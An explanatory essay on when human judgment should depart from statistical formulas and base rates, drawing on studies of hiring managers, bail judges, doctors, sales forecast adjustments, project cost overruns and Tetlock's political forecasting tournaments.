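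Managers often overruled the formula. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided each manager's total by the most exceptions possible with the available applicants, and this exception rate averaged 22%. Among managers hiring at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose job tenures were about 6% shorter.

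The economists could not see job offers, which weakens this comparison. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned him down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. The economists also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among those passed over for a red applicant, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow one did, but that estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

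The economists had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the workers. In that group, the people hired by managers who made many exceptions did not produce more per hour, so these managers do not appear to have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

These results show that managers who made many exceptions did worse than managers who made few, but not that every exception was a mistake. Frequent overrides were not a warning sign among the bail judges, since the better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying their findings to skilled work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information that applicants' CVs and other quantitative measures did not contain.

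The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others of doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Amy Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. They may do so because they know when the guidelines don't fit, but the lower rate doesn't show that they were right.

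### When people beat the algorithm

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a trial in which judges deciding on cash bail received a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessments did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Replacing the judges with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse.

The results of this trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. The trial measured how well each decision separated defendants who would misbehave from those who would not, which depends partly on how strict the decision-maker is. A score that recommends bail too often will do badly on this measure even if it ranks defendants perfectly by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and algorithm at equal release rates. Their algorithm was also hard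 to beat, since it had been developed and tested on defendants from the same city and did almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges might therefore be right to overrule a score when its cutoff is badly set, even if they would be wrong to overrule a good ranking.

Overrides can also catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where the software sometimes showed workers a wrong risk score. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. But people do not reliably notice such errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene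 on its least accurate recommendations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and concluded that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to the tools and how their responses vary.

### How far the result reaches

Recht argues that the contest between clinicians and formulas is rigged so that the formula wins almost by definition. Meehl limited it to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend, and to machine-readable data. He also scored both sides on their average results.

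His proof groups people with identical data. A forecaster who sees only those data has no basis for treating two members of a group differently, so she should give them the same probability. Her expected Brier score is lowest when that probability equals the share of the group who reoffend, so the best forecast is the group's base rate, which she can find by counting.

The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular formula has found the right rates. It also assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same data, but in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the clinician had more. Someone with extra information can beat the formula by distinguishing between people it treats as the same. The studies found that clinicians seldom did so, but no choice of scoring rule made that result inevitable.

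Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records and 14% of them will miss court. A judge notices something about 200 of them that is not in the record, and forecasts 30% for those 200 and 10% for the rest. If she is right about both groups, her Brier score is 0.1140, better than the 0.1204 for a formula that assigns 14% to everyone. If what she noticed is irrelevant, her score is 0.1268. The gain and the loss are the same size, so a judge who keeps acting on clues of this strength beats the formula only if more than half of them are real. Most of the bail judges did not meet that standard with the addresses and telephone numbers in their reports.

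Once someone has identified a useful clue, it can often be added to the formula. Angelova and colleagues suggest doing this with the information the better judges used. Wittman's scale already did something similar with psychiatrists' impressions, and Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records. An override is most useful for facts that are too rare or too new to be in the formula yet.

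Recht's argument about change over time is stronger. A formula works only while the future resembles the past, and many stop working well within a few years. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. A doctor who knows that her hospital's patients have changed since the score was built has good reason to doubt it for all of them, and to rebuild it rather than make exceptions for the patients who strike her as different. Her own experience may also be out of date. Grove and Meehl point out that clinicians trained elsewhere bring rules of thumb that may fit a new clinic no better than an imported equation.

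He also objects to scoring on averages, because doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and because patients care more about their own outcomes than about the average. This is a good argument about decisions. A judge might release a mother of young children at a somewhat higher risk than she would accept for someone else. But she can do that without lowering her estimate of the risk, and lowering it would make the forecast worse, whatever her motive.

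### Events with no formula

Forecasters of wars, financial crises or new technologies usually have no formula to overrule. They may have a base rate from a short list of past cases, which is much easier to beat than a risk score built from thousands. If something happened in two of 20 past cases, the base rate is 10%, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The forecaster may also be unsure whether the 20 cases resemble the one she is forecasting. The success of formulas against clinicians is therefore weak evidence that she should stay close to a base rate drawn from so few cases.

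The same studies describe the errors people make when they think a case is special, and forecasters can make them even without a formula to overrule. A forecaster who reads about a coup and then raises her estimate for an unrelated country is making the same mistake the weaker bail judges made after hearing about a violent crime. She can ask whether she would have considered the evidence important before the event that brought it to mind, and whether such evidence has been associated with the outcome in other cases.

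She will also find it harder to learn whether she is one of the exceptions. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each, and the results were still too noisy for the economists to be sure about individual judges. Someone who makes ten departures a year would need about 61 years to accumulate that many cases.

At the end of his 1954 book, in a passage Recht quotes, Meehl responds to a clinician who insists that this patient is different by proposing to count how often the clinician was right when he felt that way before. A forecaster's record on one-off events can be checked in the same way if she writes down a probability, a deadline and the base rate each time. The events need not be similar, because the count is of how often her departures from the base rate were right. Researchers can learn faster if many people forecast the same events, because they can pool the departures and see what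 the accurate ones have in common.

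## Adjusting forecasts of sales and project costs

Every month, planners in large companies overrule formulas' sales forecasts, and they nearly always find out whether they were right. Companies record a product's sales whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so researchers can score each change directly, which they could not do for the defendants whom bail judges detained. The main exception is a product that sells out, because its sales then understate demand.

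Software first forecasts each product's sales using only past sales. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest result. If the March forecast was 1,000 units, sales were 1,100 and the software moves 30% of the way, the April forecast is 1,030. Staff from sales, marketing, production and logistics then meet, consider promotions, price changes, weather and stock levels, and agree on a final forecast.

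Some of what planners know is decisive. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) describes a supplier to retailers whose planners knew when promotions were coming. One product averaged sales of 9,798 units during promotions and 450 otherwise. The planners' forecasts caught surges that exponential smoothing missed and were noticeably more accurate. A scheduled promotion is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows it will raise sales. Planners have weaker grounds than this for most of their adjustments.

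### Four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. In three of the four companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

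Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, say the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, but that figure fits only the manufacturers. The food company adjusted 91%. The retailer adjusted about 8%, since its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The retailer supplied most of the data, so the share for the whole dataset was 19%, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same companies.

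The 2006 paper also shows how often planners at least adjusted the software's forecast in the right direction, meaning that sales came in above the original forecast when they raised it, or below when they lowered it. The table splits the increases and the decreases separately, each at its median size.

| | Manufacturers, smaller changes | Manufacturers, larger changes | Retailer, smaller changes | Retailer, larger changes |
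|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 36% | 61% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 77% | 82% |

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it goes too far. A raised forecast beats the original only if sales land above the midpoint between the two, as in the break-even rule for probabilities. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and then sees sales of 580. Her change increased the error from 20 units to 70, and sales would have had to exceed 625 for it to help. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes went the wrong way and another 32% went the right way but too far. For downward changes, the figures were 28% and 25%. The remaining changes moved the forecast towards actual sales without overshooting, which always improves it.

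At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes that followed an upward change in the wrong direction also went the wrong way. This suggests that planners weren't simply expecting surges a month too early, since their next upward change should then usually have been right.

### Why size and direction matter

Many small adjustments seem to have had little to do with new information. Fildes and Goodwin thought that forecasters sometimes changed a figure to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts, then tire and accept the rest as they are. Planners also find a reason for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. Fildes and Goodwin illustrate this habit with an example from Taleb. On the day in 2003 when American forces captured Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News used the capture to explain a rise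 in the price of US Treasury bonds, and half an hour later used it to explain a fall. An explanation that fits a rise and a fall equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a forecast.

Planners are more likely to make a large change when they have solid information, such as a confirmed or cancelled order, because senior managers will notice a large change that goes wrong. This is an interpretation, since the companies kept no usable record of reasons, but it fits the table, where larger changes went in the right direction more often. Larger changes also overshot by more, so a planner can correctly expect an event and still exaggerate its effect.

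Upward adjustments to sales forecasts often reflect hope. Planners estimating the effect of a promotion hear from the marketing colleagues who designed it and want it to succeed. No one involved has a similar stake in a fall in sales, and Fildes and Goodwin think planners are more realistic when they forecast one.

Some upward changes were really decisions about how much to stock. The retailer's planners might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but the most extreme demand. Scored as forecasts, their upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. People confuse the two even when told not to. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the company had set a high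 target for keeping products in stock.

Average percentage error, the usual measure of accuracy, also makes upward changes look worse than they are. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 150. If sales are 200, her change removes 50 units of error, or 25% of sales. If sales are 50, it adds 50 units, or 100% of sales. The two results cancel out in units, but the bad one counts four times as much in percentages. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, reanalysed an extended dataset from the household-products company by comparing errors in units within each product. On this measure, upward changes reduced the average error by 4%, downward changes by 29%, and all changes together by 10%. Measured by average percentage error, the same upward changes had appeared to raise the error from 31% to 41%.

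Fildes and Goodwin calculated that banning upward changes to forecasts would have improved the manufacturers' average percentage error by more than 20 points, compared with the 3.6 points the planners achieved. Much of that gain probably comes from the choice of error measure. At the household-products company, upward changes were nearly useless but did no harm on average.

### What planners know that the software does not

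Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, and upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, give improvement rates from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another, so a company can't assume its own planners are near the middle.

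Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence in these data that planners made good use of information the software lacked. The planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, note that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt planners to change the next one. The software has normally already adjusted its forecast for that error, so a planner who also reacts to it may count the same evidence twice.

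Planners can also beat a formula because the formula is bad. In the 2006 paper, none of the four companies had tuned its software properly, and at the retailer a no-change forecast was more accurate than both the software and the planners. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 41% to 29%, but the no-change forecast would have had an error of about 25%. Anyone who credits a forecaster with beating a base rate should check that the base rate was reasonable.

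### Correcting the adjustments

If planners exaggerate consistently, a company can use their record to correct their forecasts. The table shows three invented examples of a planner raising the software's forecast for a product. All figures are in units.

| Planner's increase | Sales minus software forecast | Software's error | Planner's error | Error with half the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
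| 100 | −20 | 20 | 120 | 70 |
| 200 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 300 | 140 | 140 | 160 | 10 |

The correction is the fraction of her increases that best matches what happened. To find it by least squares, we multiply each increase by the figure in the second column, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared increases:

(100 × −20 + 200 × 150 + 300 × 140) ÷ (100² + 200² + 300²) = 70,000 ÷ 140,000 = 0.5

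If she next raises a forecast from 1,000 to 1,400, the company should therefore use 1,200. On the three past occasions, halving her increases would have given an average error of 43 units, compared with 110 for her forecasts and 103 for the software's. We fitted the rule to those same three cases, so the comparison overstates its accuracy, and a fair test would use later forecasts.

Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, tested a way to correct planners' changes to software forecasts at a company with 413 products. No product had enough history to analyze alone, so they pooled the products by dividing each change and each error by the software's usual error for that product. They used about 80% of the data to fit a curve that predicts the error from the size and direction of the change, then tried it on the rest. The software's average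 error was 26.0% and the planners' was 25.6%, which fell to 22.2% after correction. The planners' changes contained real information, but they had exaggerated it so much that their uncorrected forecasts were barely better than the software's.

At this company, halving every change would have been close to the best straight-line correction, but that rule does not suit every company. In the 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues tested corrections on later data. Halving the retailer's downward changes raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%, while weights fitted to the retailer's own record lowered it to 18.9%. The manufacturers' downward changes were already about the right size. For their upward changes, fitted weights reduced the error from 42.5% to 32.9%, about the same as the software alone.

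They also found that banning the smaller half of all changes didn't improve accuracy, despite the findings about size. For the manufacturers' downward changes, the error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because the ban removed many cuts that were too small but in the right direction. The main reason to skip small changes is that they waste time. One company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on 17 review meetings.

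Automatic correction can also backfire. Planners who know that a program will halve their changes may double them, or stop trying. It would be better for planners to learn from their past adjustments, but the companies made that difficult. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, yet none of the four they observed did so effectively, and the software did not clearly display past errors. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that the changes reduced accuracy and cost them money.

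### Budgets from finished projects

A team planning a tram line can take the outside view by using reference class forecasting. Planners list how far similar finished projects went over budget and use the list to estimate the risk to their own project. Suppose ten finished tram lines had overruns of −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. Five had overruns of 20% or less, and eight had overruns of 50% or less. A team that estimates its own cost at $100 million would budget $120 million for an even chance of having enough, or $150 million for an 80% chance.

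The same method works for schedules, using how late past projects finished. Seymour Fox applied it informally when he recalled how long other curriculum teams had taken. Its main strength is that forecasters don't have to foresee what will go wrong, because past overruns already reflect the problems earlier projects had. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the method's first use in project management, on the planned Tram Line 2 in Edinburgh.

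The reference class need not be a close match. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues describe a Swedish official who in 2004 had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants and storing the waste. No country had carried out such a program, and Flyvbjerg at first said he could not help. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures on the cost risk of roads, bridges, tunnels and rail lines as a minimum, reasoning that dismantling reactors must be riskier than building roads. The government could charge the nuclear industry on that basis and revise the charge as evidence came in.

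### Managers who call their project unique

Planners skip this exercise if they think no other project resembles theirs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the tendency to see a project as more unique than it is "uniqueness bias". They think the profession encourages this bias, since the Project Management Institute defines a project as an effort to create something unique. Managers may also stress novelty on purpose because it attracts funding.

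Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects how far they agreed, from one to ten, that their project was "unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects". In the 167 projects where they could compare ratings with cost overruns, each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more overrun. Their fitted line runs from about 6% under budget for projects rated one to about 38% over for projects rated ten, although the gap between the two could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 78 points. They also estimate that a project rated ten had a 37% risk of overrunning by 76% or more, compared with 1% for a project rated one, but their published coefficients imply about 30% rather than 37%. Ratings had no measurable link with delays in the 108 projects that had schedule data.

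Few of the projects were as unusual as their managers thought. The researchers looked for precedents in the same organisation or industry for the 59 projects that managers had rated seven or higher for uniqueness, and found one for every project. One manager gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic, though his company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places. But having a precedent does not make a project easy. Replacing an old computer system may be far harder at one bank than at another, even if hundreds of banks have done it.

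The ratings might therefore measure difficulty, since hard projects are more likely both to seem unusual and to overrun, even if their managers have no bias. The study offers some support for this, as managers gave higher ratings to projects with complex processing, many unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.24, and larger projects did not get higher ratings. The rating still predicted extreme overruns when the researchers included such features in the model. Unknowns in the design were also independently linked to extreme overruns in the fuller version of the model, but too weakly for the researchers to keep them in the simpler version. Difficulty as the researchers measured it does not fully explain the result. However, they relied on managers' answers to broad statements, and difficulty that those answers missed could still explain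 part of the result.

A bigger problem is that the managers rated their projects after finishing them, and someone who went 80% over budget has a good reason to remember the project as unlike any other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot rule this out. They doubt that it fully explains their results, partly because the ratings were also associated with features such as unknowns in the design. But they learned about those features from interviews after the projects had ended, so hindsight could have affected those accounts too. Ratings collected before work began would settle the question.

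The study also provides weaker evidence about departures from base rates than the sales data do, because it did not score a reference class forecast for the same projects. Managers were asked whether they agreed that their organisation had compared the business case with a record of past projects, but that agreement is not a factor in the final model of extreme overruns. This may only be because many of the comparisons were superficial, but the study provides no direct evidence that taking the outside view kept costs under control.

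Whichever explanation is right, a manager's sense that her project is unique is no reason to budget less than similar projects have cost. If that sense makes her careless, the project will probably cost more than she estimates. If it reflects real difficulty, the project will probably cost more than others in its reference class. If the link comes only from hindsight, her feeling at the start does not predict the cost, and the budget should stay at the figure for the class.

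## What accurate forecasters do with base rates in political tournaments

Someone asked whether a president will lose office this year usually lacks the software forecast that a sales planner starts from and the records of past costs that a builder can look up. She must find a base rate herself and then decide whether this president is different. Philip Tetlock put questions of this kind to experts for about two decades and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

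### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book of the same name, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on how well they distinguished events that happened from those that did not.

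Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years' experience, but they barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did no better inside their specialities than outside them. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that access to classified information made no difference either. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not.

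Those misses alone don't show that the experts should have kept to base rates. If "little or no chance" means 0%, then by the break-even rule these forecasts beat any base rate above 30%, twice the 15% miss rate. If a sure thing means 100%, these forecasts beat any base rate below 46%. Both kinds of forecast therefore beat a rule that gives each outcome 33%. But if the status quo continues 60% of the time and each of the two possible changes happens 20% of the time, an expert with this record who calls a change impossible, or continuity certain, scores worse than the base rate.

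Tetlock also compared the experts' forecasts with base rates, no-change forecasts and trend extrapolation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. CXO Advisory, summarizing Tetlock's book, reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some rules but did much worse than formulas based on fuller statistical analysis. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class III* (2015), Tetlock says that on five-year questions hardly anyone does much better than chance, and those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation.

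The economist Bryan Caplan praised Tetlock's book on Econlib (2005) but thought Tetlock had been too hard on the experts. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Caplan objected that the questions were difficult and offered only plausible answers, which helped the random guesser. A guesser could not choose growth of a million per cent, for example, which any expert would have ruled out. This is a fair defence against the comparison with chance, but it does not help against the comparison with extrapolation rules, which Collins considers the proper test.

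The experts differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called those who fitted everything to one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many sources and distrusted grand theories foxes. The foxes were more accurate, and they changed their minds more when a result surprised them. Tetlock calculated that after a surprise, foxes moved their estimates about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the rule called for a drop from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would drop to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

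### An hour of training

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast events such as missile tests and changes of leadership. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, later known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The C stands for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. Other letters stand for updating forecasts, using statistical models and reviewing mistakes. KNOW covers politics, including the powerful players and the norms that constrain them.

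Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues illustrate the comparison step in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* with a question from a later IARPA tournament, which asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which helps in estimating a base rate. At least five periods of the same length had passed since then without a launch, so the recent base rate was low, although including 2017 would raise it.

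Among volunteers who worked alone, trained forecasters had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones in the four successive years. The project assigned people at random, so the training almost certainly caused the gain, but the result doesn't show that the comparison classes were responsible. In the first year, another group took a course on examining assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, and improved by 11%, about as much as the volunteers who learned about base rates.

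In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used. They scored better when they ticked the one for comparison classes, but not when they ticked the ones for political principles. People's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable, so a better test had to be based on what the forecasters wrote.

### Explanations that mention a comparison class

Karvetski and colleagues trained a program on 200 written explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The program learned which words were typical of that half, such as "year", "last", "average" and "below". It then scored every other explanation from 0 to 1 for the probability that it used a comparison class, and the researchers checked whether forecasters whose explanations had higher average scores were more accurate.

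Forecasters who used comparison classes more in their writing were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament. It was 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, which cover 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year), the highest for any text feature the researchers measured. Squared, these correlations mean that comparison classes account for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. The boxes that forecasters ticked in the fourth year predicted accuracy less well than the text-analysis program did, with a correlation of 0.15 against 0.33.

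Longer explanations have more room for a comparison class, and their writers tend to be more accurate. In the 2019 data, length had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy and more than 0.70 with the comparison-class score. The comparison-class score predicted accuracy significantly better than length did in both datasets. A rough calculation from the 2019 figures suggests that, among people who wrote equally long explanations, the comparison-class score would have a correlation of about 0.14 with accuracy.

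The higher figure for the Good Judgment Project may partly reflect its mix of participants. In the fourth year, superforecasters wrote 83 words on average, and untrained people working alone wrote 28. The superforecasters also worked in teams and had been selected for accuracy, so good forecasters may use comparison classes more often without being more accurate because of them. Explanations that weighed opposing considerations correlated with accuracy almost as strongly, at 0.20 and 0.28. Cato Unbound reports a similar pattern among Tetlock's experts, with the hedgehogs saying "moreover" more often than "however".

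Also, a forecaster who mentions a comparison class in an explanation may have adopted its base rate, moved slightly away from it or dismissed it. The correlations are evidence that accurate forecasters look for base rates more often than others do, but they can't show how far those forecasters depart from the base rates or how often they are right to do so.

### Frequent small changes

Volunteers could change a forecast at any time until the question closed. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed these changes in more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points.

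The researchers sorted 515 forecasters by how often and how far they moved on one half of the questions, then scored them on the other half. Those who made small, frequent changes averaged 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. (This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

The size and frequency of forecast changes seem to matter for different reasons. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started no better than others but improved more as news arrived. Good base rates may help explain the accurate first forecasts. Training made the changes about 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that forecasters who start from a stable base rate give less weight to each new story. They compare this with FiveThirtyEight's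 models of the 2016 presidential election, where the model that combined polls with economic indicators moved less than the one that used polls alone.

Most forecasters slightly underreacted to news. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final scores became up to 4% worse. Making every change 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, and about 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes.

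Another test suggests that some forecasters overreacted. Under Bayes' rule, the squared changes on a question should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 10%, that is 0.09. A forecaster who rises to 40%, falls back to 10% and ends at 0% has a total of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19. If her totals are usually this high, she is reacting to noise. Forecasters who made large changes exceeded the expected total by 0.074 on average, and those who made small changes by only 0.006. The two tests are compatible because the first scored only the final forecast while the second counted every change, so someone can change her forecast too much along the way and still end up short of what the evidence supports.

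The sales planners' small changes were a bad sign, but the planners were changing a formula's forecast, sometimes only for show, while the volunteers were revising their own forecasts and competing purely on accuracy.

A forecaster can change her forecast only slightly and still be far from the base rate. If the base rate is 10% and she moves from 60% to 55%, she is still 45 points above it. Atanasov and colleagues measured changes from the previous forecast, so their results provide little evidence about how far accurate forecasters end up from the base rate.

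### Why a crowd's average should be more extreme

In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II* (2015), Tetlock attributes the project's success to the right people, teamwork, training and an "extremizing algorithm". The algorithm averaged many people's forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%, so an average of 70% might become 84%.

Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others argued in 2014 that making averaged forecasts more extreme improves accuracy, partly because probabilities have limits. Someone who ought to say 95% can be too high by at most five points but too low by much more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

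The second reason is that forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and each of three forecasters has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each correctly says 75%, so the average is 75%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and say 96%. The algorithm can recover that answer by raising the average's odds to a power, in this case 3. If all three forecasters had read the same article, though, they would have only one piece of evidence, and 75% would be right. The best power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

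This is consistent with the common finding that individuals are overconfident. If each of the three says 80% when her own evidence supports only 75%, all three are overconfident, but their average of 80% is still far below 96%. A single forecaster shouldn't take the success of extremizing as a reason to be bolder, because extremizing corrects for evidence that she doesn't have.

Pushing the average forecast away from 50% also makes sense only if the forecasters started there. If they started from another base rate, the algorithm should push the average away from that rate. With a base rate of 10% and the same three pieces of evidence, each forecaster should say 25%, and someone with all the evidence should say 75%. The algorithm would instead push the average of 25% away from 50%, down to about 4%.

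Tetlock and colleagues tested a method that starts from the base rate and uses the pattern of individual departures from it to estimate how much separate information the forecasters have. On questions about nuclear weapons and national borders, it beat a simple average for forecasts five and ten years ahead. At 25 years the simple average was slightly better, perhaps because disagreements at that range came mostly from random error rather than different knowledge.

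### Forecasts scored against base rates

Those questions provide the closest thing to a scored record of departures from base rates in political forecasting. Tetlock asked them of 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists. Both groups estimated the chances that each country on a list would declare that it had nuclear weapons within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022.

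Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with a rule that gave every case the actual frequency of events over the period. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule was harder to beat than any base rate available at the time. Its weakness was that it gave Sweden the same probability as Pakistan.

The table shows Brier scores for the 25-year nuclear forecasts, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

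| | Countries that declared nuclear weapons | Countries that did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 12% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both groups scored worse than the base rate on the countries that did not declare nuclear weapons, because they overestimated the risk for some of them. Their forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea more than made up for this. The specialists gave those three countries an average probability of 72% and the other countries an average of 9%.

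Tetlock and colleagues also counted every forecast above 50%, across all three periods. No base rate was higher than 23%, so each of these forecasts was a large upward departure.

| | Forecasts above 50% | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 66 | 77% |
| Nuclear weapons, non-specialists | 83 | 55% |
| Borders, specialists | 74 | 76% |
| Borders, non-specialists | 151 | 73% |

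Overall, 263 of the 374 forecasts (70%) came true. Moving from a base rate of 12% to a forecast of 80% breaks even if 46% of such forecasts come true, so departures of about that size improved on the base rate in all four groups. The non-specialists' nuclear forecasts exceeded the break-even point by the smallest margin. If they had all been 100%, the break-even point would have been 56%, and they would have scored slightly worse than the base rate.

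The 374 forecasts provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because all the nuclear successes came from the same three countries, with many people forecasting each one over several periods. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, which he and his colleagues acknowledge made success easier. Even so, non-specialists did slightly worse than the base rate on nuclear weapons over five years. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both beat the base rate overall, but specialists did no better than non-specialists.

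The nuclear specialists' advantage may have come from a few simple facts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that one could reproduce their forecasts by asking whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it fears for its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. In 1997, one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea because international sanctions were "no match for nationalist passions" there. Such forecasts depart from the base rate for the whole list, but they could also be described as using a narrower reference class, since countries with a weapons program and a dangerous enemy acquire the bomb more often than countries like Sweden.

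### Departures from a crowd or a market price

Forecasters can also depart from a crowd's forecast or a market price. These are not base rates, since they already include other people's evidence about the case, but they can also serve as benchmarks. In the 2019 tournament, IARPA combined the forecasts into a daily consensus. Karvetski and colleagues compared each person's forecasts with the consensus for the same question and day, and found that the average forecaster scored 0.01 worse. Some individuals beat the consensus, but on average, departing from it slightly reduced accuracy.

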